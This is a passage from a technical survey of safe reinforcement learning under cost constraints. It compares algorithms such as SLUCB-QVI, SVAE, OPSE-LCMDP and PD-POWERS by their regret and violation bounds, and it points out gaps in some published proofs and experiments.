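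The agent drives at 0.4, where the mean cost is 0.2. Once it knows this cost to within 0.1, it can conclude that $\gamma\le0.3/0.4=0.75$, so speeds up to 0.53 are safe. Once it knows the cost to within 0.02, it can conclude that speeds up to 0.73 are safe. It can also speed up as it learns, and driving faster lets it measure $\gamma$ more precisely.

SLUCB-QVI, by Amani and colleagues, works this way with many features. It requires a known safe action in every state, along with that action's cost. At each step it considers only actions whose upper bound on cost is within the limit, and takes the one with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward. The known safe action always qualifies, so the algorithm never reaches a dead end.

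The set of allowed actions can grow only if there are intermediate actions to try. With only the speeds 0 and 0.8, the agent could never rule out that the faster one costs 0.8. Amani and colleagues therefore assume that the features of each state's actions are star-convex, meaning that for every action, the agent can also choose any action on the straight line between it and the safe action. They support this assumption with an example of two actions. The example works with a lower limit, but they set the limit at 2, which is higher than any cost their assumptions allow, so an agent would know from the start that both actions are safe.

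They also give a version that limits the mean cost over the agent's random choice of action. This version doesn't need intermediate actions, since the agent can randomize between the two speeds.

As with OptPess-LP, the best action may lie outside the allowed set, so rewards need a larger bonus. Amani and colleagues multiply the usual bonus by $1+2H/(\tau-c_0)$, where $c_0$ is the highest cost of any known safe action. The regret is of order

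$$\frac{H^3}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{d^3K}.$$

If the agent doesn't know the costs of its safe actions, it can measure them first. This takes between $16\log K/(\tau-c_0)^2$ and $64\log K/(\tau-c_0)^2$ tries for each state and step. With $K=10{,}000$ episodes and a margin $\tau-c_0$ of 0.3, that is at least 1,600 tries for each state and step, which is too many for a method meant to handle very many states.

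In simulations with five features, SLUCB-QVI had no violations in 10,000 episodes. Amani and colleagues chose its confidence radius by hand, though, so the simulations don't test the radius in their theorem.

### A gap in the proof, and sets with holes

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues found an error in the regret proof of SLUCB-QVI in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025). The proof requires that the planned value change only slightly when the estimates change slightly. That is true if the agent always chooses from the same actions, as in the unconstrained result that Amani and colleagues borrowed. But in SLUCB-QVI the allowed actions depend on the estimated costs, so a tiny change in those estimates can add or remove a very good action.

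Suppose that in the speed example a car can drive at up to 1/3 or at 2/3 and above, but not in between. If the upper bound on $\gamma$ is just over 0.6, the highest allowed speed is 1/3. If it is just under 0.6, the highest allowed speed is 2/3. With star-convex sets there are no such jumps, and Roknilamouki and colleagues use this to repair the proof. For a known safe action with zero cost, which makes $\tau$ itself the margin, the new bound is of order

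$$\Bigl(1+\frac1\tau\Bigr)\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)\,d^3H^4K}.$$

The repair adds only the logarithm. For small margins, the new bound is smaller than the original by a factor of about $H$, because Roknilamouki and colleagues use a separate bonus for uncertain costs, and that bonus doesn't have to account for errors in future rewards.

Sets with holes occur in practice. At a junction, a car may safely wait or accelerate and merge ahead of another car, but anything in between causes a collision. For these cases, Roknilamouki and colleagues propose NCS-LSVI, which begins with $K'$ episodes of random actions close to the known safe one. These are all safe, because costs are linear and a small change in features can't raise the cost by much. By varying the actions in every direction, the agent learns all the weights, and it can then certify that a distant action is safe without trying the unsafe ones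 in between.

This requires a full ball of actions of some radius $\varepsilon$ around the safe action in every state. It also requires short line segments of actions near the limit, for costs between $\tau-\iota$ and $\tau$, so that small changes in the estimates don't cause jumps there.

The opening phase can be extremely long. The theorem requires at least

$$K'\ \ge\ \frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2}\Bigl(\frac{16\beta_2^2}{\iota^2}-1\Bigr),$$

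where $\beta_2$, the multiplier in the cost radius, is at least $\sqrt d$. With five features and $\varepsilon=\iota=0.1$, that is eight million episodes. In their driving simulation, 2,000 opening episodes were enough for regret to level off, and the car never broke the constraint. However, the constraint it had to learn was to keep to its lane. A separate, previously trained module prevented collisions by blocking actions.

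### Certifying the future as well

Neither of these algorithms can handle the robot on the ramp, because both assume that every state has a safe action. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) allow states with no safe action. Their costs also depend on the next state, and the limit must hold for every next state an action could lead to.

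Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, runs the backward recursion with upper bounds on costs. With high probability, the resulting subgraph lies inside the true safe subgraph, so the agent stays safe as long as it stays within it. Data from one state also reduce the upper bounds in states with similar features. When this certifies an action on some ramp, the ramp joins the safe set, and the action that leads to the ramp can join in the same backward pass.

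The agent starts from a known safe subgraph, with a known cost at each step. It also has to know which next states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that if the agent overlooks a possible next state, it may end up there and break the limit. And if it wrongly believes that an action can lead to a dead end, it will never try that action, which might be the best one.

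Exploration is also harder, because the robot may avoid an action whose immediate cost it knows exactly if it is unsure about a state two steps later. LSVI-NEW therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about the current move, about later parts of the subgraph and about the first step, which determines what the agent gets to see. The proof also assumes star-convexity, and that similar actions have similar rewards and futures. Otherwise an action close to the best one could lead to a much worse outcome.

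The regret is of order $H^3\sqrt{d^3K}/\Delta$. The margin $\Delta$ is the limit minus the highest cost in the known subgraph, minus an allowance for how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. If an action can lead to very different states, the allowance may be so large that $\Delta$ is zero or negative, and then the theorem gives no bound.

Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm must have regret at least on the order of $\max(dH\sqrt K, H/\Delta^2)$. They conclude that the dependence on $\Delta$ is necessary, but as in the bandit result of Pacchiano and colleagues, they prove this only for a term that doesn't grow with $K$.

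### Learning without a known safe action

If the agent knows no safe action, its first action may break the limit. Algorithms for this setting therefore aim to keep the total hard violation small. They use lower bounds on costs, so they rule out an action only when the data show that it is unsafe.

Xiong, Du and Huang introduced this approach for ordinary tables of states and actions in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023). Their algorithm SUCBVI, as Zuo and colleagues describe it, handles costs that depend only on the state. Its violation is of order $\sqrt{SHK}$, which is what the visit-count sum from the OptCMDP analysis would give with one counter per state. If the cost also depends on the action and the step, the sum gives $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is about seven times as large in the running case of 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps.

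The authors of Triple-Q treat linear rewards and dynamics. Wei, Liu and Ying, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, assume that every state has a safe action, which the agent doesn't know. In episode $k$, their algorithm LSVI-AE takes the action that maximises

$$Q_h(s,a)-Z\,\bigl[c^-_h(s,a)-\tau\bigr]_+,$$

where $Q$ is an optimistic estimate of the reward to come, $c^-$ is the lower bound on cost and $Z$ is a penalty of at least $k$. An action that might be within the limit carries no penalty. The penalty never falls, so unlike the price in a primal-dual method, cheap actions can't pay for expensive ones.

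An action that the agent knows will exceed the limit by $x$ carries a penalty of at least $kx$. It can bring at most about $H$ in extra reward, so the agent takes it only if $x$ is below about $H/k$. Over all steps and episodes, these overruns add at most on the order of $H^2\log K$ to the total violation. The rest of the violation comes from costs that the agent underestimates.

Wei and colleagues state the total error as $H\sqrt{dK}$ for linear costs, but the radius they define grows as $\sqrt d$, so the errors add up to $dH\sqrt K$. They also allow smooth nonlinear costs, with a bound that depends on how hard the cost function is to learn. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ and does not depend on a safety margin, because the agent never has to avoid an action that might be safe.

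They also prove that some violation of order $\sqrt K$ is unavoidable, because small overruns are hard to detect. Suppose one action's average cost is 0.005 above the limit and another's is 0.005 below it, and each observed cost is either 0 or 1. Even after 10,000 tries, an agent without prior knowledge can't reliably tell them apart, so it will choose the wrong one about half of the time, for a total violation of about 25. If every unsafe action is well over the limit, the agent can do much better.

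### Is it safer to take risks early?

Wei and colleagues argue that aggressive exploration at the start makes learning safer overall. They say the agent needs to find out quickly which actions are safe, partly by trying some that look dangerous, and that most later episodes then benefit.

The argument holds for an agent that starts with no knowledge. In the one-step example, if neither action is known to be safe and the limit is 0.4, an agent that uses upper bounds can't certify either action at first. If it picks the action with the lower upper bound and has tried only the risky one, it may never switch, because the risky action's bound falls towards 0.7 while the untried action's stays at 1. Over 10,000 episodes, the total violation would be 3,000. An agent that uses lower bounds plays the risky action until that action's confidence radius falls below 0.3, which takes about 380 tries with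 OptCMDP's radius. The total violation reaches about 110 and then stops growing.

The cautious methods above can still be safer than aggressive exploration, because an agent that knows a safe action can avoid any violation. Even without that knowledge, an agent could explore less aggressively, for example by always choosing the action with the lowest lower bound on cost. It would then try the risky action fewer than 100 times, for a violation of about 30. Most of the violation of 110 therefore comes from looking for reward rather than safety. The extra violation can be worthwhile, because an agent that only looks for low costs would also ignore a rewarding action with a cost of 0.35.

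The proof gives no reason to keep the penalty mild in early episodes either. The steps of the regret bound that involve $Z$ hold for any penalty, and a larger one only reduces the violation. An agent that refused every action whose lower bound on cost exceeds the limit, from the first episode on, would avoid the $H^2\log K$ term. It would still be optimistic about unknown costs, which is all the bounds require, without tolerating known overruns.

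Wei and colleagues tested LSVI-AE on a 10-by-10 grid with hazards, where it earned about as much reward as an unconstrained algorithm at a much lower cost. A primal-dual version learned little. The experiment didn't include a cautious algorithm such as that of Amani and colleagues, so it can't show which approach is safer in total.

### SVAE, which learns the safe subgraph from outside

SVAE, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, needs no known safe action and allows dead ends. It assumes only that the starting state has some safe policy. Before each episode, it works backwards through the steps.

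First, it decides which actions might be safe. An action remains a candidate if

$$\hat c_h(s,a)-\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell}{n}}\le\tau,\qquad \ell=\log\frac{32\,S^2AHK}{\delta},$$

and every next state the agent has seen after it still has a candidate action. Here $n$ is the number of visits. LSVI-NEW had to know all possible next states in advance, but SVAE can wait until it observes a bad one. With high probability, the candidates include every truly safe action, so the estimated subgraph shrinks towards the true one from outside.

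Second, SVAE estimates each action's future reward and adds a bonus that depends on how much rewards and later values have varied so far. It plays the candidate with the highest estimate. If a state has no candidates left, it plays the action that looks best there.

Suppose that going right offers the robot more reward. With $\delta=0.05$, 10,000 episodes and exact estimates, the robot has to try each action on the ice about 112 times, and accelerating on the ramp about 253 times, before it can rule these actions out. This takes about 480 visits to the ramp, and therefore about 4,800 episodes, because only one in ten moves to the right leads there. Once the last of these actions is ruled out, the backward pass also removes the ramp and the move to the right. The total violation is about 240. If moving right led to the ramp a tenth as often, the robot would need about ten times as many episodes,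 but the violation would hardly change.

### How hard it is to recognise an unsafe action

Zuo and colleagues turn this calculation into a general measure. For an action that costs too much itself, the difficulty is

$$\kappa_h(s,a)=\frac1{(c_h(s,a)-\tau)^2}.$$

For an action that is unsafe only because of where it leads, it is

$$\kappa_h(s,a)=\min_{s'}\frac{\kappa_{h+1}(s')}{P_h(s'\mid s,a)},$$

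where the minimum is over the dead ends it can lead to, and $\kappa_{h+1}(s')$ is the sum over all actions there. The identification complexity $\mathcal C$ adds up the difficulty of all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach.

Each action on the ice has a difficulty of $1/0.6^2\approx2.8$. Braking on the ramp therefore has a difficulty of 5.6, and accelerating has a difficulty of $1/0.4^2=6.25$. These add up to about 11.8 for the ramp, which makes 118 for going right. All other unsafe actions are in states that no safe policy reaches, so $\mathcal C=118$. Multiplying by $2\ell$, about 40 here, gives the 4,800 episodes.

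Zuo and colleagues show that in tasks where the paths to the dead ends form a tree, any rule that eliminates an unsafe action with error probability at most $\delta$ must try that action at least $\kappa\log(1/\delta)$ times, up to a constant.

### What the bounds say

The regret bound for SVAE is

$$\tilde O\Bigl(\sqrt{SAH\,W}+S\sqrt{AH^3M}+S^2AH^2\Bigr),$$

where $M$ is the smaller of $K$ and $\mathcal C$, and $W$ is the smaller of $K\,\mathrm{Var}^*$ and $\mathbb V_\Sigma$.

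$\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy. $\mathbb V_\Sigma$ is the variance the agent encounters, added up in each episode until the first unsafe action.

The first term is the regret from learning about rewards. Since $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is at most $H^2/4$, this term is at most of order $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$, the best possible rate without constraints. It can be much smaller when a constraint removes randomness. In the hall, only going right has a random outcome, so with fixed rewards every safe policy for the robot has zero variance, and regret grows only logarithmically with $K$.

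More generally, the variance due to random moves is at most $\tfrac14 w^2B$, where $B$ is the largest number of random moves on any safe path and $w$ is the largest difference in later value between the possible results of one move. If the possible results of each move all have the same later value, then $w = 0$ and random moves add no variance.

The second term is the regret from learning to recognise unsafe actions. It grows as $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ until $K$ exceeds $\mathcal C$, then stops growing. This rate is larger than the unconstrained rate by a factor of $\sqrt S$.

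The violation is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$. The first term is the visit-count sum again. The second term arises because the agent can enter a state with no candidate actions. This can happen only through a transition it has never seen, since otherwise it would already have ruled out the action that led there. There are at most $S^2AH$ such transitions, and each can add at most $H$ to the violation, in a single episode. In the running example, the second term is 50,000, compared with about 7,000 for the first term after 10,000 episodes. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least $\Delta_c$, the first term becomes $SAH/\Delta_c$ and no longer grows with $K$, apart from logarithmic factors, because each such action takes about $1/\Delta_c^2$ tries to rule out and each try adds about $\Delta_c$ to the violation.

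Zuo and colleagues also construct tasks with a given variance $v$ and identification complexity of order $\Gamma$ in which every algorithm has regret of at least the order of

$$\sqrt{SAHKv}+\sqrt{SAH\min\{K,\Gamma\}}.$$

The variance term matches the upper bound, though the construction covers only small variances, up to $H/128$. The identification term is smaller than SVAE's by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, or about 32 in the running example. So some regret from identifying safe actions is unavoidable, but exactly how much is still an open question.

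### The synthetic experiments

Four sets of simulations accompany the theory, all with a limit of 0.6 and 10,000 episodes. The clearest set tests the identification complexity, using a tempting first action that leads with some probability to a state where both actions exceed the limit by the same amount. The results are averages over 20 runs.

| Chance of the dead end | Overrun there | $\mathcal C$ | Times the agent took the unsafe action | Visits to the dead end | Total violation |
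|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 125 | 117 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 932 | 46.5 | 9.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 111 | 127 | 26 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,057 | 214 | 21.4 |

The number of times the agent takes the unsafe action is nearly proportional to $\mathcal C$. As in the robot example, a rarer dead end delays learning but doesn't increase the total violation, while a smaller overrun leads to more visits and a larger total violation.

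In another test, SVAE with the backward pass never re-entered a branch after the data had shown a dead end three moves later. A version without the backward pass, which evaluated each action only by its own cost, entered another 9,910 times on average, and its violation was 1,994 instead of 12.

Adapting to the observed variance of later values, instead of assuming the largest possible variance, avoided only about one poor choice in 10,000 episodes. Zuo and colleagues had scaled all reward bonuses down to 0.3% of their theoretical size, which left little exploration to reduce.

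The largest test is a five-by-five grid with 20 steps per episode. The direct way to the goal exceeds the limit, so the agent has to take a detour. SVAE had 8% less violation and 45% less regret than a version of SUCBVI adapted to this task, counting only the positive part of each episode's regret. In the last 500 episodes, SVAE earned slightly more reward than the best safe policy (10.55 against 10.48) because it still broke the limit occasionally.

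These runs also used much smaller bonuses than the theorem requires. Zuo and colleagues multiplied SVAE's reward bonus by 0.0003 and its cost radius by 0.3, after trying several settings on separate grids. With the full radius, SVAE would need about 5,300 tries in each state at each step to rule out an action that costs 0.7, compared with about 480 with the reduced radius. When Zuo and colleagues chose the settings, they also checked that SVAE had not ruled out any safe action, which requires knowing the true costs.

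## Large state spaces with linear structure

The algorithms for episode budgets described so far keep counts or tables for every combination of state, action and step, which becomes impractical when there are many states. With a million states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 50 million counters. An agent updates only ten of them per episode, so it needs at least five million episodes to try every action once in every state at every step. DOPE's planning program would have $5\times10^{13}$ unknowns.

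Several of the step-wise methods in the last section describe states and actions with features instead of counting visits to them. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, also use features, but with an episode budget, and guarantee that no episode exceeds it. They give the example of a drone, which can briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain its battery.

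### Features instead of counts

In a linear CMDP, costs are weighted sums of $d$ known features $\phi(s,a)$, as in those methods, and so are rewards and transition probabilities:

$$r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^r_h,\qquad c_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta^c_h,\qquad P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s').$$

The model is easiest to picture when the features are positive and add up to one. The next state is then drawn from one of $d$ sources, each with its own distribution over next states, and the features give the probability of using each source. Two actions with similar features therefore have similar distributions over next states, even in states that the agent has never seen.

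This makes planning much smaller. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, its expected value is

$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=\phi(s,a)^\top w,\qquad w=\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V(s').$$

So the agent only has to learn the $d$ numbers in $w$. It estimates them by regression, predicting the value of the next state from the features of each past visit.

The confidence radius now depends on how well the past data cover the direction of $\phi(s,a)$. With $\phi_i$ for the features of the $i$-th visit at step $h$, the basic radius is

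$$\beta_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top .$$

If every state-action pair has its own feature, this is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits, much like the earlier radius. With shared features, the agent also learns about actions it has never taken. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has taken an action with features $(1,0)$ 99 times. The radius is 0.1 for that action, 0.13 for an untried action with features $(0.9,0.1)$, and 1 for an untried action with features $(0,1)$.

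The visit-count sum also has a replacement. Each visit multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda_h$ by $1+\beta^2$. If features have length at most 1, the determinant after $K$ visits is at most $(1+K/d)^d$, so the squared radii can't add up to much:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K\beta_k^2\;\le\;2d\ln\Bigl(1+\frac Kd\Bigr),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^K\beta_k\;\le\;\sqrt{2dK\ln\Bigl(1+\frac Kd\Bigr)} .$$

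With five features and 10,000 episodes, the radii at one step add up to at most 872, however many states there are.

The agent has to multiply $\beta$ by a factor $C$ of order $dH$. The factor includes $H$ because later costs can add up to that much. In place of $d$, $\sqrt d$ would be enough if the agent fixed the values of later states before seeing any data. But it computes them from the data, so the bound has to hold for every set of values it might compute, which adds another factor of $\sqrt d$.

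### OPDOP, the first result

Before this, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, gave what they describe as the first efficient policy optimisation algorithm with guarantees for CMDPs with function approximation. Their algorithm, OPDOP, uses a slightly different model, the linear mixture, where the features describe a whole transition:

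$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\psi(s,a,s')^\top\theta_h .$$

For example, a designer might have $d$ simulators and know that reality is a mixture of them with unknown weights. Neither model includes the other.

OPDOP is a gradual primal-dual method that overestimates rewards and underestimates costs. It needs no baseline policy, but it uses the margin of some safe policy to cap the Lagrange multiplier. Its regret and signed constraint violation are both of order $dH^3\sqrt K$.

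Prediction errors contribute $dH^2\sqrt K$ to the regret, and the gradual updates contribute about $H^3\sqrt K$. The published bound covers both with one expression. For large $d$, the first term dominates, which is why later papers list OPDOP's bound as $dH^2\sqrt K$.

These bounds don't depend on the number of states, but the amount of computation may. For each action it considers, the agent has to add up $\psi(s,a,s')V(s')$ over all next states. Ding and colleagues suggest estimating the sum from random samples when there is no formula for it.

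### One family of policies instead of a linear program

OPSE-LCMDP, by Kitamura and colleagues, combines high estimates of a policy's reward with high estimates of its cost, as OptPess-LP does. It is given the rewards and costs of single actions, a safe policy and that policy's margin $\tau-c_0$, and learns only the dynamics. The paper requires a utility to stay above a threshold, so this report rewrites its formulas in terms of costs.

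OptPess-LP's linear program has unknowns for every state, so it is no use here. Truncation causes a second difficulty. For any policy, the agent estimates the cost from step $h$ onwards as

$$Q^c_h(s,a)=c_h(s,a)+\Bigl[\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w^c+C\,\beta_h(s,a)\Bigr]_{0}^{H-h},$$

where $\hat w^c$ comes from regression on the estimated costs of later states and the bracket keeps the result between 0 and $H-h$. Efroni and colleagues had already found no way to fit such truncation into a linear program. It also undermines the usual theory of multipliers, because truncated values are no longer weighted sums of occupancies.

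Kitamura and colleagues therefore don't look for the best policy of all. They search a family with one member for each price $\lambda$:

$$\pi^\lambda_h(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\frac{Q^r_h(s,a)+Q^\dagger_h(s,a)-\lambda\,Q^c_h(s,a)}{\kappa}\Bigr).$$

This is a softmax policy, which gives every action a positive probability and better actions a higher one. Here $Q^r$ is the optimistic reward, and $Q^\dagger$ is the enlarged bonus that makes up for overstated costs. The constant $\kappa$ sets how much the policy randomises. The agent can compute the policy by backward induction, since the values at each step depend only on later steps.

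Before each episode, the agent chooses a price as follows:

1. It estimates the cost of the policy with the highest allowed price. If even this estimate is over budget, it plays the known safe policy.
2. Otherwise, it tries a price of zero. If that policy's estimated cost is within budget, it plays it.
3. Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the interval between a price that is too low and one that is high enough, and plays the policy at the upper end.

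In the one-step example, with all rewards and costs known and $\kappa=0.1$, suppose the search starts with prices between 0 and 8. After ten halvings, the price is 1.172, and the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.492. Its expected cost is 0.395, within the budget of 0.4, and its reward is 0.545, compared with the best possible 0.55. This agent finds the price before it acts, whereas the primal-dual agent in the same example learned it by exceeding the budget for 39 episodes.

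Safety holds for the same reason as in OptPess-LP, since the agent checks that a policy's pessimistic cost is within the budget before playing it. A poor search would therefore reduce reward without violating the budget.

### Why the policies are soft

In the one-step example, a greedy policy takes only one of the two actions at any price. Softmax makes the cost a continuous function of the price, so at some price the estimated cost meets the budget.

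The confidence radii also require smoothness, because the proof has to approximate every value function the agent might compute with one from a finite set. A greedy agent might switch actions after a tiny change in its estimates, and the resulting jump in predicted cost would invalidate this argument, as similar jumps did in the original proof for SLUCB-QVI.

The randomness reduces the reward by at most $\kappa H\ln A$ per episode, where $A$ is the number of actions. In the theorem, $\kappa$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, so the total loss over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt K$.

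### When the agent plays the safe policy

The agent can stop playing the safe policy once it knows enough about where that policy leads. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the highest-price policy passes the test whenever the expected sum of the safe policy's radii is at most $(\tau-c_0)/(4C)$. So in each of the $K_0$ episodes in which the agent plays the safe policy, that sum is larger. Squaring it and using the bound on squared radii gives, up to constants,

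$$K_0\,\frac{(\tau-c_0)^2}{16\,C^2}\;\le\;2dH^2\ln\Bigl(1+\frac Kd\Bigr),\qquad\text{so}\qquad K_0\le\tilde O\Bigl(\frac{d^3H^4}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\Bigr).$$

With five features, ten steps and a margin of 3, this is about 139,000 episodes before constants and logarithms.

The regret bound needs more than this. It requires a limit on the number of episodes in which the safe policy is still uncertain, including those in which the agent plays another policy. The paper's argument appears to have a gap here, because the agent may learn nothing about the safe policy while playing another one.

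Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1.4000001. Action $a$ costs 0.4, earns nothing and leads to a state where the second step costs 1. The known safe policy takes action $b$, which costs 0.9, earns 1 and leads to a state where the second step is free. Its margin is about 0.5. Until the agent learns where the actions lead, it must assume that the second step costs 1 after either one, so $a$ seems to cost 1.4 and $b$ 1.9. The highest-price policy chooses $a$ and passes the test, so the agent never falls back on the safe policy. The remaining budget lets it try $b$ only about once in five million episodes. Until then it loses one unit of reward per episode, and a budget closer to 1.4 would prolong the delay. The published regret bound doesn't account for this delay because it depends only on the safe policy's margin.

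The safety guarantee is unaffected. The paper also has a simpler algorithm for bandits, which tests the safe policy's own radius and plays that policy until the radius is small. A similar test would probably close the gap here too.

### Regret and running time

The stated regret bound is

$$\tilde O\Bigl(\frac{H^4}{\tau-c_0}\sqrt{d^5K}+H^2\sqrt{d^3K}+\frac{d^3H^4}{(\tau-c_0)^2}\Bigr),$$

with no violation in any episode. The middle term is the regret of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear problems without constraints. The first term is larger by a factor of $dH^2/(\tau-c_0)$. It comes from the enlarged bonus, which is about $4H/(\tau-c_0)$ times the cost bonus, as in OptPess-LP. The agent has to predict how much of this bonus a policy will collect under unknown dynamics, so it adds a further bonus for errors in that prediction.

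The bound is large even for small problems. With five features, ten steps and a margin of 3, the first term falls below $HK$ only after about 350 million episodes. Still, with five actions, this term is smaller than DOPE's leading term once there are more than 250 states.

The main achievement of OPSE-LCMDP is its running time. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff has regret and hard violation of order $\sqrt K$, but its computation grows as $K^H$, which is $10^{40}$ for 10,000 episodes of ten steps. OPSE-LCMDP needs on the order of $H$ halvings per episode, up to logarithms, or roughly 170 in this case before constants. Each halving requires action values only at states the agent has already visited, so the work grows with the amount of data instead of the number of states. After 10,000 episodes with 5 actions, each halving requires about 500,000 values for each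 of the three quantities.

The method handles only one constraint, because it finds the Lagrange multiplier by halving an interval, which only works with a single multiplier. It also assumes a fixed starting state. Kitamura and colleagues describe step-wise limits as a special case in which each forbidden action has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget, and no policy can cost less than zero.

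### The experiments

Kitamura and colleagues compared OPSE-LCMDP with the algorithm of Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff on three kinds of task, each with four steps per episode, and averaged the results over ten runs. Two were small enough to run DOPE as well: random tasks with five states, and media streaming with a buffer of five packets. The third had 100 states, three actions and five features. OPSE-LCMDP never exceeded the budget, while the earlier algorithm kept exceeding it. OPSE-LCMDP's regret levelled off, and it stopped playing the safe policy after about 10,000 episodes.

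The experiments used much smaller bonuses than the theory requires. In the task with 100 states, the theorem's multiplier $C$ would be at least of order 20, while the multipliers listed for the experiments are 1 or 2. The enlarged bonus and $\kappa$ were also set by hand.

Kitamura and colleagues didn't run DOPE on the largest task because its program has 120,000 unknowns and at least as many constraints, which makes a matrix with more than $10^{10}$ entries. Nearly all of those entries are zero, and with one extra unknown for each state, action and step, fewer than a million are nonzero. An ordinary solver could probably handle one such program, so the main obstacle is having to solve it before each of many thousands of episodes.

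### Rewards that change between episodes

Two papers from 2026 drop the assumption that rewards stay the same. An adversary may choose new rewards for every episode, and the agent learns them only after it has chosen its policy. Regret is then the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best single policy in hindsight that meets the budget.

Changing rewards cause trouble for primal-dual methods because the optimal dual variable can change with them. In the one-step example, it is 1.17, but it would be 0.17 if the risky action's reward dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. The usual proofs rely on a fixed optimal dual variable, and OPDOP caps its own dual variable at a multiple of the largest value the optimal one can take.

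Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, replace the cap with a pull towards zero. Their algorithm, PD-POWERS, updates the price as

$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\Bigl[(1-\rho)\lambda+\eta\bigl(\tilde V_c-\tau\bigr)-\nu\Bigr]_+,$$

where $\tilde V_c$ is the optimistic estimate of the last policy's cost, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\rho$ and $\nu$ are small constants. This keeps the price under control without a known margin. The agent also mixes a little uniform randomness into its policy before every update, so that no action's probability gets so close to zero that it takes many episodes to recover.

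For both regret and signed violation, PD-POWERS has a bound of order

$$\sqrt{d^2H^3K},$$

which matches the lower bound on regret for linear mixtures without constraints. It improves on OPDOP by a factor of $\sqrt H$, because its regression gives less weight to observations with a high estimated variance. DOPE+ saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ for a similar reason. However, the bound only takes this form when $d$ is at least of order $H^{3.5}/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin of some safe policy. With ten steps and a margin of 3, that is about 350 features.

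The same changes lead to a weaker result in the linear model, where Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, prove bounds of order $K^{3/4}$ for regret and signed violation. Their proof has to cover all possible value functions. Each time the agent mixes in randomness, its policy becomes more complicated and the set to cover grows, so after $n$ mixings the confidence radius is larger by a factor of order $n$. The proof for linear mixtures doesn't have to do this, because a linear mixture has one set of unknown weights whatever the values of later states.

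If the agent mixed in every episode, the radius would never shrink enough. It therefore mixes only once every $K^{3/4}$ episodes, so it mixes $n=K^{1/4}$ times in total, which leads to the rate of $K^{3/4}$. With 10,000 episodes, the agent mixes ten times, once every 1,000 episodes.

| Algorithm | Dynamics | Rewards | Known safe policy | Leading term of regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
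| OPDOP | linear mixture | fixed | no | $dH^3\sqrt K$ | same order, signed |
| OPSE-LCMDP | linear | fixed and known | yes | $H^4\sqrt{d^5K}/(\tau-c_0)$ | zero |
| PD-POWERS | linear mixture | changing | no | $\sqrt{d^2H^3K}$ for large $d$ | same order, signed |
| Linear version | linear | changing | no | $K^{3/4}$ | same order, signed |

Only OPSE-LCMDP protects against violation in each episode, and it requires a known safe policy and fixed rewards. The two methods for changing rewards bound only signed violation, and they require full information about rewards after each episode, including the rewards of actions the agent didn't take. This requirement suits a designer who changes the objective from day to day better than it suits rewards that depend on traffic or a user's mood, which are among the uses Yu and colleagues suggest. The mean costs stay fixed in both papers.

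### What linearity demands of a real task

The linear model is more restrictive than it looks, because the features have to predict the probability of every next state. In the picture with $d$ sources, the old state affects the new one only through the choice of source. That might suit a service where each action puts a customer into one of a few moods, but not a robot whose next position depends on its exact current one.

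If a robot's moves are deterministic and can lead to 10,000 different cells of a map, the model needs at least 10,000 features, because no smaller set of sources can produce that many different deterministic outcomes. With a linear mixture, five features are enough for a map of any size if the designer has an exact simulator for each of five wind conditions and only their frequencies are unknown. But the designer must then already know nearly everything about how the robot moves.

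A small mismatch also matters more for pessimism about costs than for optimism about rewards. Suppose the best linear prediction understates a policy's true cost by 0.1. Early in learning, the radius is large enough to cover the error. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks but the error stays, and eventually the agent accepts a policy that is up to 0.1 over budget. It can then exceed the budget in every later episode while its estimated cost remains within budget.

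## Safe regions and shields

In the linear model, an agent predicts the cost of an untried action from that action's features. It can also make predictions from nearby measurements. For example, a rover that has measured flat ground can infer that the next metre is probably flat. Safe-region methods use such inferences to certify a region as safe, then enlarge it by measuring near its edge. A shield instead uses a hazard model supplied in advance and blocks any action that could break a formal rule under that model.

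### Inferring safety from nearby states

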